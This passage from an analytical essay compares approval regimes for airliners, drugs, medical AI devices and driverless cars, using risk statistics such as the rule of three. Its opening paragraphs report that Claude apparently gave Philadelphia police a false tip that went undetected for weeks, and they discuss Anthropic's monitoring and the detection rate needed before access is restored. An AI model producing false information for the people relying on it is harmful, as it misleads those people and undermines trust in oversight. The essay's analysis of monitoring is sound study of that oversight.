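But the false tip had gone undetected for weeks, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring could have missed other incidents. In the rule of three, this means that D, the detection rate, was lower than it had seemed, and that a long period without reported incidents was weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic's condition for restoring access fits this reasoning. It said access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these", so it first has to prove the detection rate, not that Claude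 has stopped misbehaving.

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They had never chosen to use Claude and had no record of its behaviour to judge it by. People in that position depend on the developer to find its system's failures and report them promptly.

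## Approval before use: aircraft and medicines

Airline passengers and patients can't inspect an engine or a pill, so they too depend on someone else to find its faults. Governments do part of that job by requiring evidence of safety before anyone may sell an airliner or a drug, though neither industry began with such rules. To produce that evidence, aircraft makers rely heavily on analysis of the design, while drug makers rely on trials in people.

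### How flying became a licensed business

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and until 1926 anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without federal permission. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. Much of the industry had asked for the law, because it thought too few people would buy tickets without it. Requiring approval can therefore speed up the use of a technology as well as slow it down.

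Flying became safe only gradually after licensing began. In 1929 US airlines had 24 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown. In 1959, when jet airliners were new, the US rate was about 40 fatal accidents per million departures. It fell below two within ten years and is now around 0.1. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculates that a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

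By the late 1950s, more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea, although a flight was then hundreds of times more likely to end in a fatal accident than it is now. Passengers accepted that risk to save several days.

The record improved partly because investigators worked out why aircraft crashed and published their findings. In 1954, less than two years after the Comet entered service as the first jet airliner, two of them broke up in the air. British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal cracked. Other manufacturers, including Boeing, could then design against the same fault. The Comet had passed its official tests, so its certificate had not been enough to show it was safe.

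### One in a billion

US and European regulators now require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. This limit applies to each *failure condition*, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, rather than to the aircraft as a whole.

Official guidance explains where the number came from. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

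Nobody can demonstrate a rate that low by flying. Under the rule of three, it would take three billion flight hours without the failure, or more than 800 years for 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day. Manufacturers therefore measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one of three hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. Checking each system's rate takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, so a few months of testing can support the one-in-a-billion figure.

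The calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently, which testing them separately can't establish. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. The crew steered with the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, but more than 110 people died in the crash landing. Designers now have to look for single events that could disable every backup.

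Software needs a different method because it doesn't wear out. It fails when its design is wrong for some situation, and three copies of the same program will fail together. Regulators therefore ask developers to follow a process, which is stricter when the consequences of failure are worse, rather than to show a failure rate. For the most critical programs, developers must trace the code to written requirements and test every decision in it. This method has no obvious equivalent for a language model, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line.

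Analysts also have to predict what people will do. Boeing installed software on the 737 MAX that could push the nose down based on one sensor, and assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. Two crews did not regain control, and 346 people died in crashes in October 2018 and March 2019. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The FAA's ban lasted 20 months.

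### Twin-engine flights over oceans

Long flights by twin-engine airliners are the clearest case of regulators loosening a limit as evidence accumulated. From 1953, a US rule kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and a twin that lost one had to land before the other failed. Jet engines were far more reliable, but the limit stayed. Airlines crossing the North Atlantic had to fly twins on longer routes or use aircraft with three or four engines, which burned more fuel. In 1980 the head of the FAA told a Boeing executive that he would never let twins fly long routes over water.

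Five years later the FAA began to allow it, under rules known as ETOPS, short for "extended-range twin-engine operations". Trans World Airlines was soon flying twin-engine Boeing 767s across the Atlantic under a 120-minute limit. In 1988 the FAA raised the maximum to 180 minutes for airlines that had already flown for a year under the 120-minute limit.

Each extension depended on how often engines of that type shut down in flight across the whole world fleet. If each engine shuts down λ times per hour, independently of the other, the chance that one stops and the other then stops before the aircraft reaches an airport d hours away is about

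2 × λ² × d

for each hour of flight. The FAA's limits on shutdowns then imply the following:

| Longest permitted diversion | Most shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Implied chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | about 1 in 420 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | about 1 in 910 million |

The permitted distance nearly tripled while the implied risk fell by a factor of nine, so engine reliability had to improve by more than the distance increased.

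The programme could move at this speed because the regulator counted engine shutdowns rather than crashes. A twin-engine aircraft that loses one engine nearly always lands safely, so shutdowns did little harm but were common enough to measure. The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine hours of experience before it considered a new combination of airframe and engine. At the highest shutdown rate allowed for 120-minute flights, that would produce about 12 shutdowns, which is enough for a rough estimate, but it would provide almost no information about a one-in-a-billion event.

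Shared causes are again the weak point. In 1983 mechanics left an oil seal off each of the three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three engines lost their oil near Miami, and the crew landed on one they had managed to restart. ETOPS airlines therefore have to avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. The rules can't remove every shared cause. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic, lost both engines and glided to the Azores. All 306 people on board survived.

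In 1995 Boeing persuaded the FAA to approve the new 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before it had carried any paying passengers. Boeing had designed the aircraft for long ocean flights, and the evidence included running an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground. European regulators weren't satisfied and initially approved it for only 120 minutes, with 180 to follow after a year of good service. The two authorities disagreed about how far testing could replace a track record. The 777's later service gave the FAA little reason to regret its decision, but by 1995 regulators also had ten years of experience with earlier twin-engine aircraft.

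Regulators can also narrow an approval after granting it. In 2018 the FAA found that blades in some Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787 could crack, and cut the limit on those aircraft's flying time to a diversion airport from 330 minutes to 140. Airlines could keep using the aircraft on shorter or less remote routes. A regulator that can only approve or ban a product must either accept a new risk or take every unit out of use.

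### Proof of safety, then proof of benefit

US drug law developed after disasters. Until 1938 a company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and sold it as a raspberry-flavoured syrup. The company had tested the syrup's flavour but not its toxicity, and the syrup killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

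The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, though not that it worked, before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set time, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

The next change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug does what its maker claims. They also required companies to wait for the FDA's explicit approval, whereas previously the agency's silence had counted as approval.

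Thalidomide was a failure of safety, but the main new requirement was proof of benefit. The two are hard to separate, since patients accept hair loss from a drug that cures their cancer but not from one that does nothing. Most candidates also turn out not to be good enough. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval. The usual sequence is:

| Stage | People | Typical length | What researchers look for |
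|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Safe doses |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Signs of benefit, common side effects |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Benefit compared with a placebo or existing treatment |
| FDA review | None | About 6–12 months | Whether benefits outweigh risks |
| Phase 4 | Thousands | After approval | Rare or delayed harm |

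Development, including laboratory work and the gaps between trials, often takes ten years or more. Even then, if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, that only rules out a rate above one in 1,000, so a drug that kills one user in 10,000 can pass every stage before approval.

Approval delays a drug's use without making it gradual. Almost nobody outside a trial can take the drug until it is approved, and then any doctor can prescribe it. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. If doctors had been allowed to give Vioxx only to a slowly growing number of closely monitored patients, much as airlines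 were allowed to extend their routes in stages under ETOPS, the same evidence might have appeared after far fewer injuries.

### Lives lost to delay

Delaying an effective drug can kill patients, as approving a harmful one can, but the deaths caused by delay are much harder to identify. Regulators who approve a harmful drug face angry families and hearings in Congress, while few families ever learn that a delayed drug might have saved a relative. Critics of the FDA argue that this imbalance makes the agency too cautious.

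The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs introduced in the US fell from about 41 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict that introductions would have stayed at about 41 without the law. If the missing drugs were mostly useless, the drugs that still reached the market should have been better on average, and doctors should have prescribed more of them after trying them. Peltzman found little sign of this and concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions would.

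Other economists disputed both steps of Peltzman's argument. New drugs were already becoming scarcer before 1962, and they became scarcer in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, where the rules changed less. They estimated that regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, which explains only part of the fall. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) objected to how Peltzman inferred a drug's value from its sales.

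The second objection seems more important, because the argument depends on how quickly doctors would recognize useless drugs without trials. Suppose ten new drugs appear together and trials take four years. One drug would save 2,000 lives a year, and each of the others would cause 300 deaths a year by replacing better treatment. If doctors can't tell them apart, waiting for the trials means 8,000 people die whom the good drug would have saved, but it prevents 10,800 other deaths. If doctors would drop the bad drugs after a year, waiting prevents only 2,700 deaths and does more harm than good.

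Direct evidence on this favours the 1962 law. Congress also told the FDA to review drugs that companies had introduced since 1938 with proof of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had found that 1,051 of 3,443 products lacked good evidence that they worked. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years. Some may have had a benefit that nobody had measured properly, but ordinary use had not removed the doubtful products from the market.

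Delays in approving particular drugs still led to deaths. British doctors could prescribe beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, for years before US doctors could use them as widely. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Faster FDA approval might have saved many heart patients but also exposed many people to this injury, which the trials had missed.

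Regulators can cut much of the delay without accepting weaker evidence. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made decisions much faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. Reviewers were still assessing the same kind of evidence, so the result supports faster review rather than lower evidence requirements.

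The Covid-19 vaccines show how short the whole process can be. Pfizer and BioNTech got emergency authorisation in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, with results from a trial of more than 43,000 people. The companies overlapped the phases and began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Infections were also so common that the trial had 170 cases within months, 162 of them among people given the placebo. A trial for a disease that takes ten years to develop could not have produced a result that quickly, however much money was spent on it.

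### Ether and X-rays

Some medical inventions spread almost at once. On October 16, 1846, William Morton, a Boston dentist, used ether to keep a patient from feeling an operation on his neck. Surgeons in London were using it before the end of December, about as soon as a ship could carry the news and someone could build an inhaler. Wilhelm Röntgen announced X-rays at the end of 1895, and by February 1896 doctors were using them to photograph broken bones.

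No agency had to approve either one, but that can't fully explain their rapid adoption. Joseph Lister needed no one's permission either when he published his method of killing germs in wounds with carbolic acid in 1867, yet many surgeons took a generation to accept it. *Slow Ideas* (2013), by the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande, compares ether with antisepsis. Ether immediately stopped patients' screaming. Antisepsis prevented infections that would have appeared days later, and the acid burned the surgeon's hands. A surgeon could verify that ether worked in one operation, but verifying antisepsis took a careful count of deaths.

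Doctors could easily see the benefits of ether and X-rays, but not the harms. From 1847, many surgeons replaced ether with chloroform, which was more dangerous. In late nineteenth-century tallies, about one in 3,000 operations with chloroform ended in death, compared with one in 15,000 with ether. A surgeon who did 100 operations a year with chloroform would have seen one death from it in 30 years on average, far too few to notice the difference. Doctors reported X-ray burns within months, but the cancers took years to appear. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-rays for Thomas Edison, lost both arms and died in 1904. International limits on exposure came only in the 1930s.

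Quick adoption therefore shows that people can see a benefit, not that they have checked the risk. Diagnosis is a difficult case because a patient may feel reassured as soon as a doctor or an AI calls a scan normal, but may not learn for two years that the answer was wrong.

### What AI can diagnose in a simulation

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses cases step by step. Its "orchestrator" runs a simulated panel of medical experts that decides what to ask, studies the answers, revises its list of possible diseases and orders more tests if it needs them (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). Most earlier medical AI received all the symptoms and results at once.

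The very hard cases were 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly. General physicians got 36% right with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money scored 81% on the very hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

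These differences are too large for better physicians' notes or a few disputed answers to remove, but they leave several other things unproved. An earlier account of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains that a language model called the Gatekeeper held each case file and revealed information when the doctor or the AI asked for it. Unlike the Gatekeeper, a real patient may be frightened, deaf or unconscious. Patients may also forget a symptom, describe it badly or leave out how much they drink.

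The journal also deliberately chooses rare cases for its puzzles, and each has a definite answer. A system that excels at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for people who just have a cold. The emergency cases are a better guide here, but they came from a database of hospital admissions, which leaves out people doctors sent home.

The physicians worked alone, and EconoTimes notes that Microsoft did not compare the AI with teams of specialists. In practice, a general physician refers a baffling case to someone else, so the 36% doesn't mean that doctors fail two-thirds of such patients. A hospital deciding whether to use MAI-DxO would need to compare it with its own specialists, or with specialists who have the AI's help.

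A correct diagnosis also has to lead to better treatment. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Lapid reports that the first test will be sorting patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. This should show whether MAI-DxO remains accurate in the hospital. A further trial would be needed to show whether patients live longer when a hospital acts on its advice.

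In another *Science* study, from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel gave OpenAI's o1 the records of real emergency patients whom the hospital had already treated. The model matched or beat doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In one case it correctly suspected that a patient's lupus, an autoimmune disease, was causing their symptoms. o1 is now about two years old, so current models may well do better. But this part of the study had only 76 patients, and a model that made a fatal mistake once in 100 cases would have a 47% chance of getting through 76 without one. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

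### What regulators have authorised

AI is already common in medicine, though mostly not the generative AI behind MAI-DxO and chatbots. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 AI devices that the FDA has authorised, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Of these, 1,230 are in radiology, and none used generative AI. The true total may be higher, since IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA doesn't consider its list comprehensive.

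Few of these devices went through anything like a drug trial. Most of them (1,553 of 1,614) used the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Mesko explains that this normally needs no new clinical trial. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires makers of high-risk devices to supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

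Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and published papers for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward from the start. Three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

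Three is very few, even allowing for trials the search may have missed because they didn't name the device, and for software that hardly needs a study of death rates because it only sharpens a scan. So medicine's reputation for demanding proof before use comes from drugs, and an AI device can reach hospitals much faster than a drug can. The FDA can accept weaker evidence partly because a doctor normally interprets the output. The safety of many devices therefore depends on human review, which has the weaknesses found in the mammogram experiments described earlier.

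A few devices work without that doctor. LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The maker's page, Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*, limits it to people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with this eye disease. It also warns that the test does not replace a full eye exam and that people with blurred vision should see an eye doctor anyway. Authorisation alone does not cover a clinic's costs, but since 2021 US clinics have had a billing code for such tests "without physician interpretation", which Cataract & Refractive Surgery Today's *AI Beyond the Clinic* (2026) credits with helping the tests move beyond pilot trials.

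The task suits unattended AI because mistakes do limited harm. EyeArt, a competing system, catches 96% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clears 88% of those without it, according to Cataract & Refractive Surgery Today. Suppose 100 of 1,000 diabetic patients have more than mild disease. EyeArt would refer 96 of them and miss four, and it would also refer 108 of the other 900. Those 108 would spend an afternoon on an unnecessary eye exam. The four missed patients would be in real danger, but the disease usually develops slowly and another screening may catch it. Many patients would otherwise get no eye exam, so the AI should often be compared with no screening rather than with a specialist.

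AI devices also change more often than engines or drugs. The FDA lets a maker submit a plan in advance listing which software changes it may make without asking again and which need a new review. This deals with part of the problem of replacing a model, at least for narrow devices. Generative AI is harder, because nobody can list all the questions users will ask it. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA asked how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

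### A screening trial and the step beyond it

Breast cancer screening has some of the best evidence for any medical AI. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored every mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk ones and two read the rest, using the AI's marks. Screening with AI required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers.

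Some cancers found by screening would never have done any harm, so a better test than the number found is the number of *interval cancers*, which appear between one screening and the next and include the dangerous ones that screening missed. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that the AI group did not do appreciably worse. The trial didn't measure deaths, which would take many more years.

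In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received permission for its system to sign off clearly normal mammograms in the EU without a radiologist reading them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026) reports that at least one radiologist still reads all other mammograms. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the system could save a lot of radiologists' time in countries that are short of them.

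The MASAI results make Vara's approach plausible, but the trial didn't test it. MASAI used another company's software and showed that one reader with AI can replace two for low-risk images. Going from one reader to none removes the last person who could notice a cancer the AI had missed, and the error might go unnoticed until the woman found a lump. Vara's system could still be the better choice, since two radiologists miss cancers too. To find out, screening programmes would have to keep counting interval cancers among the women the AI had cleared, and the answer would take two years.

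### Prescribing without a doctor

Utah's waivers go furthest so far in letting AI do what the law reserves for doctors. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots by October 2026, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme, which is some sign of growing acceptance despite objections from members of the state's medical licensing board.

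Nolla's acne software was the first in any US state to get a legal way to issue new prescriptions, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). But as with Doctronic's refills, the pilot would have to reach its last stage before most patients got a prescription that no doctor had seen.

Utah's design has more in common with ETOPS than with a drug approval. It starts with low-risk cases, widens permission in stages and can stop if something goes wrong. The state relies on disagreements between the software and a physician, which are frequent and fairly harmless, much as the FAA relied on engine shutdowns. But a tired or hurried physician can easily agree with a bad prescription, whereas a crew can't overlook a stopped engine. The FAA could also draw on hundreds of thousands of engine hours from airlines around the world, while Nolla can reach its final stage after treating no more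 than 600 patients.

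## Use before proof: cars, and the driverless car

Cars came into mass use without staged limits like Utah's or a safety-acceptance period like the airliner's. Americans had 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and 15.1 million in 1923, when few states tested drivers and no federal rule covered the safety of a car's design. Millions of people relied on cars daily when driving was about 18 times as deadly per mile as it is now. Regulators and the public hold driverless cars to a much stricter standard.

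### A century of road deaths

The figures below come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table published by the US Federal Highway Administration.

| Year | Registered vehicles | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 15.1 million | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 30.1 million | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1950 | 49.2 million | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1966 | 93.9 million | 50,894 | 5.50 |
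| 1972 | 118.8 million | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1990 | 188.8 million | 44,599 | 2.08 |
| 2014 | 260.4 million | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 297.5 million | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The early rates are approximate. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives a rate of 18.65 for 1923, the first year for which anyone estimated national mileage. The council, which counts deaths slightly differently, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12 in its *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*.

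States were slow to license and test drivers. Missouri required licences from 1903 but didn't examine applicants until 1952, according to *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997). In 1930 only 24 states required a licence and only 15 required an exam. FHWA's *Driver Licensing* notes that all states have required licences only since 1954 and exams only since 1959, when Americans had 71 million vehicles.

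Federal rules for the cars themselves came even later. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, a year after the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. By then, about 1.5 million people had died on American roads, based on the sum of FHWA's yearly figures. The act let the government set safety standards for new cars and made manufacturers tell owners about defects. Unlike aircraft makers, car makers still don't need the government's approval before they sell a new model. They certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the government can test the cars later and order a recall.

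The death rate fell by about 3% a year both from 1923 to 1965 and from 1966 to 2014, so the long trend doesn't show that the act helped. But the rate had been rising just before the act, from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. Federal researchers estimated that seat belts, airbags and other safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Manufacturers would probably have fitted some of this equipment without the act, though they had been able to fit seat belts for years and mostly hadn't.

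### Why people put up with the danger

A car gave its owner a large benefit from the first day, and the risk was hard to notice. In 1923 there was one death for every 845 vehicles, so most owners could drive for a lifetime without a fatal crash.

Drivers also chose the risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times as high as involuntary ones. He inferred this from people's behaviour, which doesn't show whether they accept a risk or underestimate it. Drivers do seem to underestimate theirs. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 93% of the American participants rated themselves more skilful than the median driver. People who believe this may assume that their own risk of dying is below average.

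The deaths were also scattered. In 1929 about 81 people died on American roads each day, mostly one or two at a time in different towns. Congress would probably have passed a national car safety law before 1966 if 81 people had died every day in a single crash.

Pedestrians hadn't chosen the risk from cars, and many objected. In 1920s cities, most people killed by cars were pedestrians, many of them children. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require devices limiting cars to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. So the car won acceptance partly because the people who benefited from it outvoted those most at risk.

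### Why driverless cars face a stricter standard

Passengers in a driverless car have no control over it. They also gain less than the first motorists did, because today's passengers could take an ordinary taxi instead. When things go wrong, they can blame one company rather than thousands of separate drivers.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" to spread (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Drivers' overconfidence may be part of the reason. If most people think they drive better than average, a car that is slightly better than average will seem to them like a worse driver than they are.

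But some of it is reasonable, because the average includes drunk drivers. Suppose drunk drivers cause a third of road deaths while driving only a small share of the miles. A sober driver's death rate is then about a third below average, so a sober person who switches to a car that is 10% safer than average increases the danger, while a drunk person who switches greatly reduces it.

The law also requires more of driverless cars than of human drivers. A teenager can get a licence after a road test of less than half an hour, and in California needs only $30,000 of insurance per injured person. To carry paying passengers there without a driver, a company needs permits from two state agencies and has to show it can pay $5 million in damages.

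### How many miles would prove it safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a policy research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They started with the simplest case, in which nobody dies during the test.

The US traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer whose cars have driven about 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death can be 95% confident that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

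This is the most favourable case, and even cars twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test. If deaths do occur, developers need far more driving to learn the rate:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than people's, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals people's | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
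| The cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test detects it | 11 billion | about 500 years |

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and writing rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

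Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, points out that the calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes during the test (discussion quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). A developer that updates its software every few weeks can't meet that condition.

### Waymo's record

Waymo accumulated its mileage by carrying passengers. It began as a Google project in 2009, now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars had driven 7.14 million miles without a driver by October 2023, when Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared them with human drivers. Waymo reports that the total had reached 271.3 million by June 2026.

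That is almost exactly RAND's 275 million, and Waymo must have passed it soon afterwards. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the human death rate includes crashes like this, and counting the death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so its record can't yet show much about deaths.

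Waymo's service is growing quickly. In September, Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) reported public driverless rides in 14 cities. In November, Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reported 15. Sataua reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. Americans drive 271 million miles in about 45 minutes, so Waymo's share of the country's driving is still small.

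The evidence on injuries is better. Waymo compares the crashes it has to report to the federal government with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. It leaves freeways out of the human figures, adjusts those figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

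| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row works out to about three serious crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small could be partly luck, but even if Waymo's true average is nearer nine, the reduction would still be about 85%. Waymo also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

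The comparison may be biased because Waymo's cars are often empty, while a human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger. This probably explains little of the difference, because airbags can inflate in an empty car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%.

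That is Waymo's own assessment, but an independent study also favours the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, analysed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, after removing duplicates and scrapes too minor for a person to report. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

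IIHS is more critical of the federal data and thinks the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

Reimer objects that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so old miles may be weak evidence about the present cars. This is a limitation, but Waymo drove about 97% of its miles after October 2023. Kusano and colleagues also found an 85% reduction in injury crashes at 7.14 million miles, close to today's 82%. The advantage has therefore lasted through many software updates and several new cities, which is some reason to expect it to last through the next update.

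### The freeway ban

None of these comparisons settles whether Waymo is safe on freeways, where it began carrying passengers in California in November 2025. In May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled thousands of vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

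On November 5, three Waymos entered another closed construction area, on Route 101 south of San Francisco. Separately, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department said the repeated incursions endangered construction workers. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

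Ten days later, Chen (2026) reported new recalls in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Rivers (2026) wrote in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles and also dealt with cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

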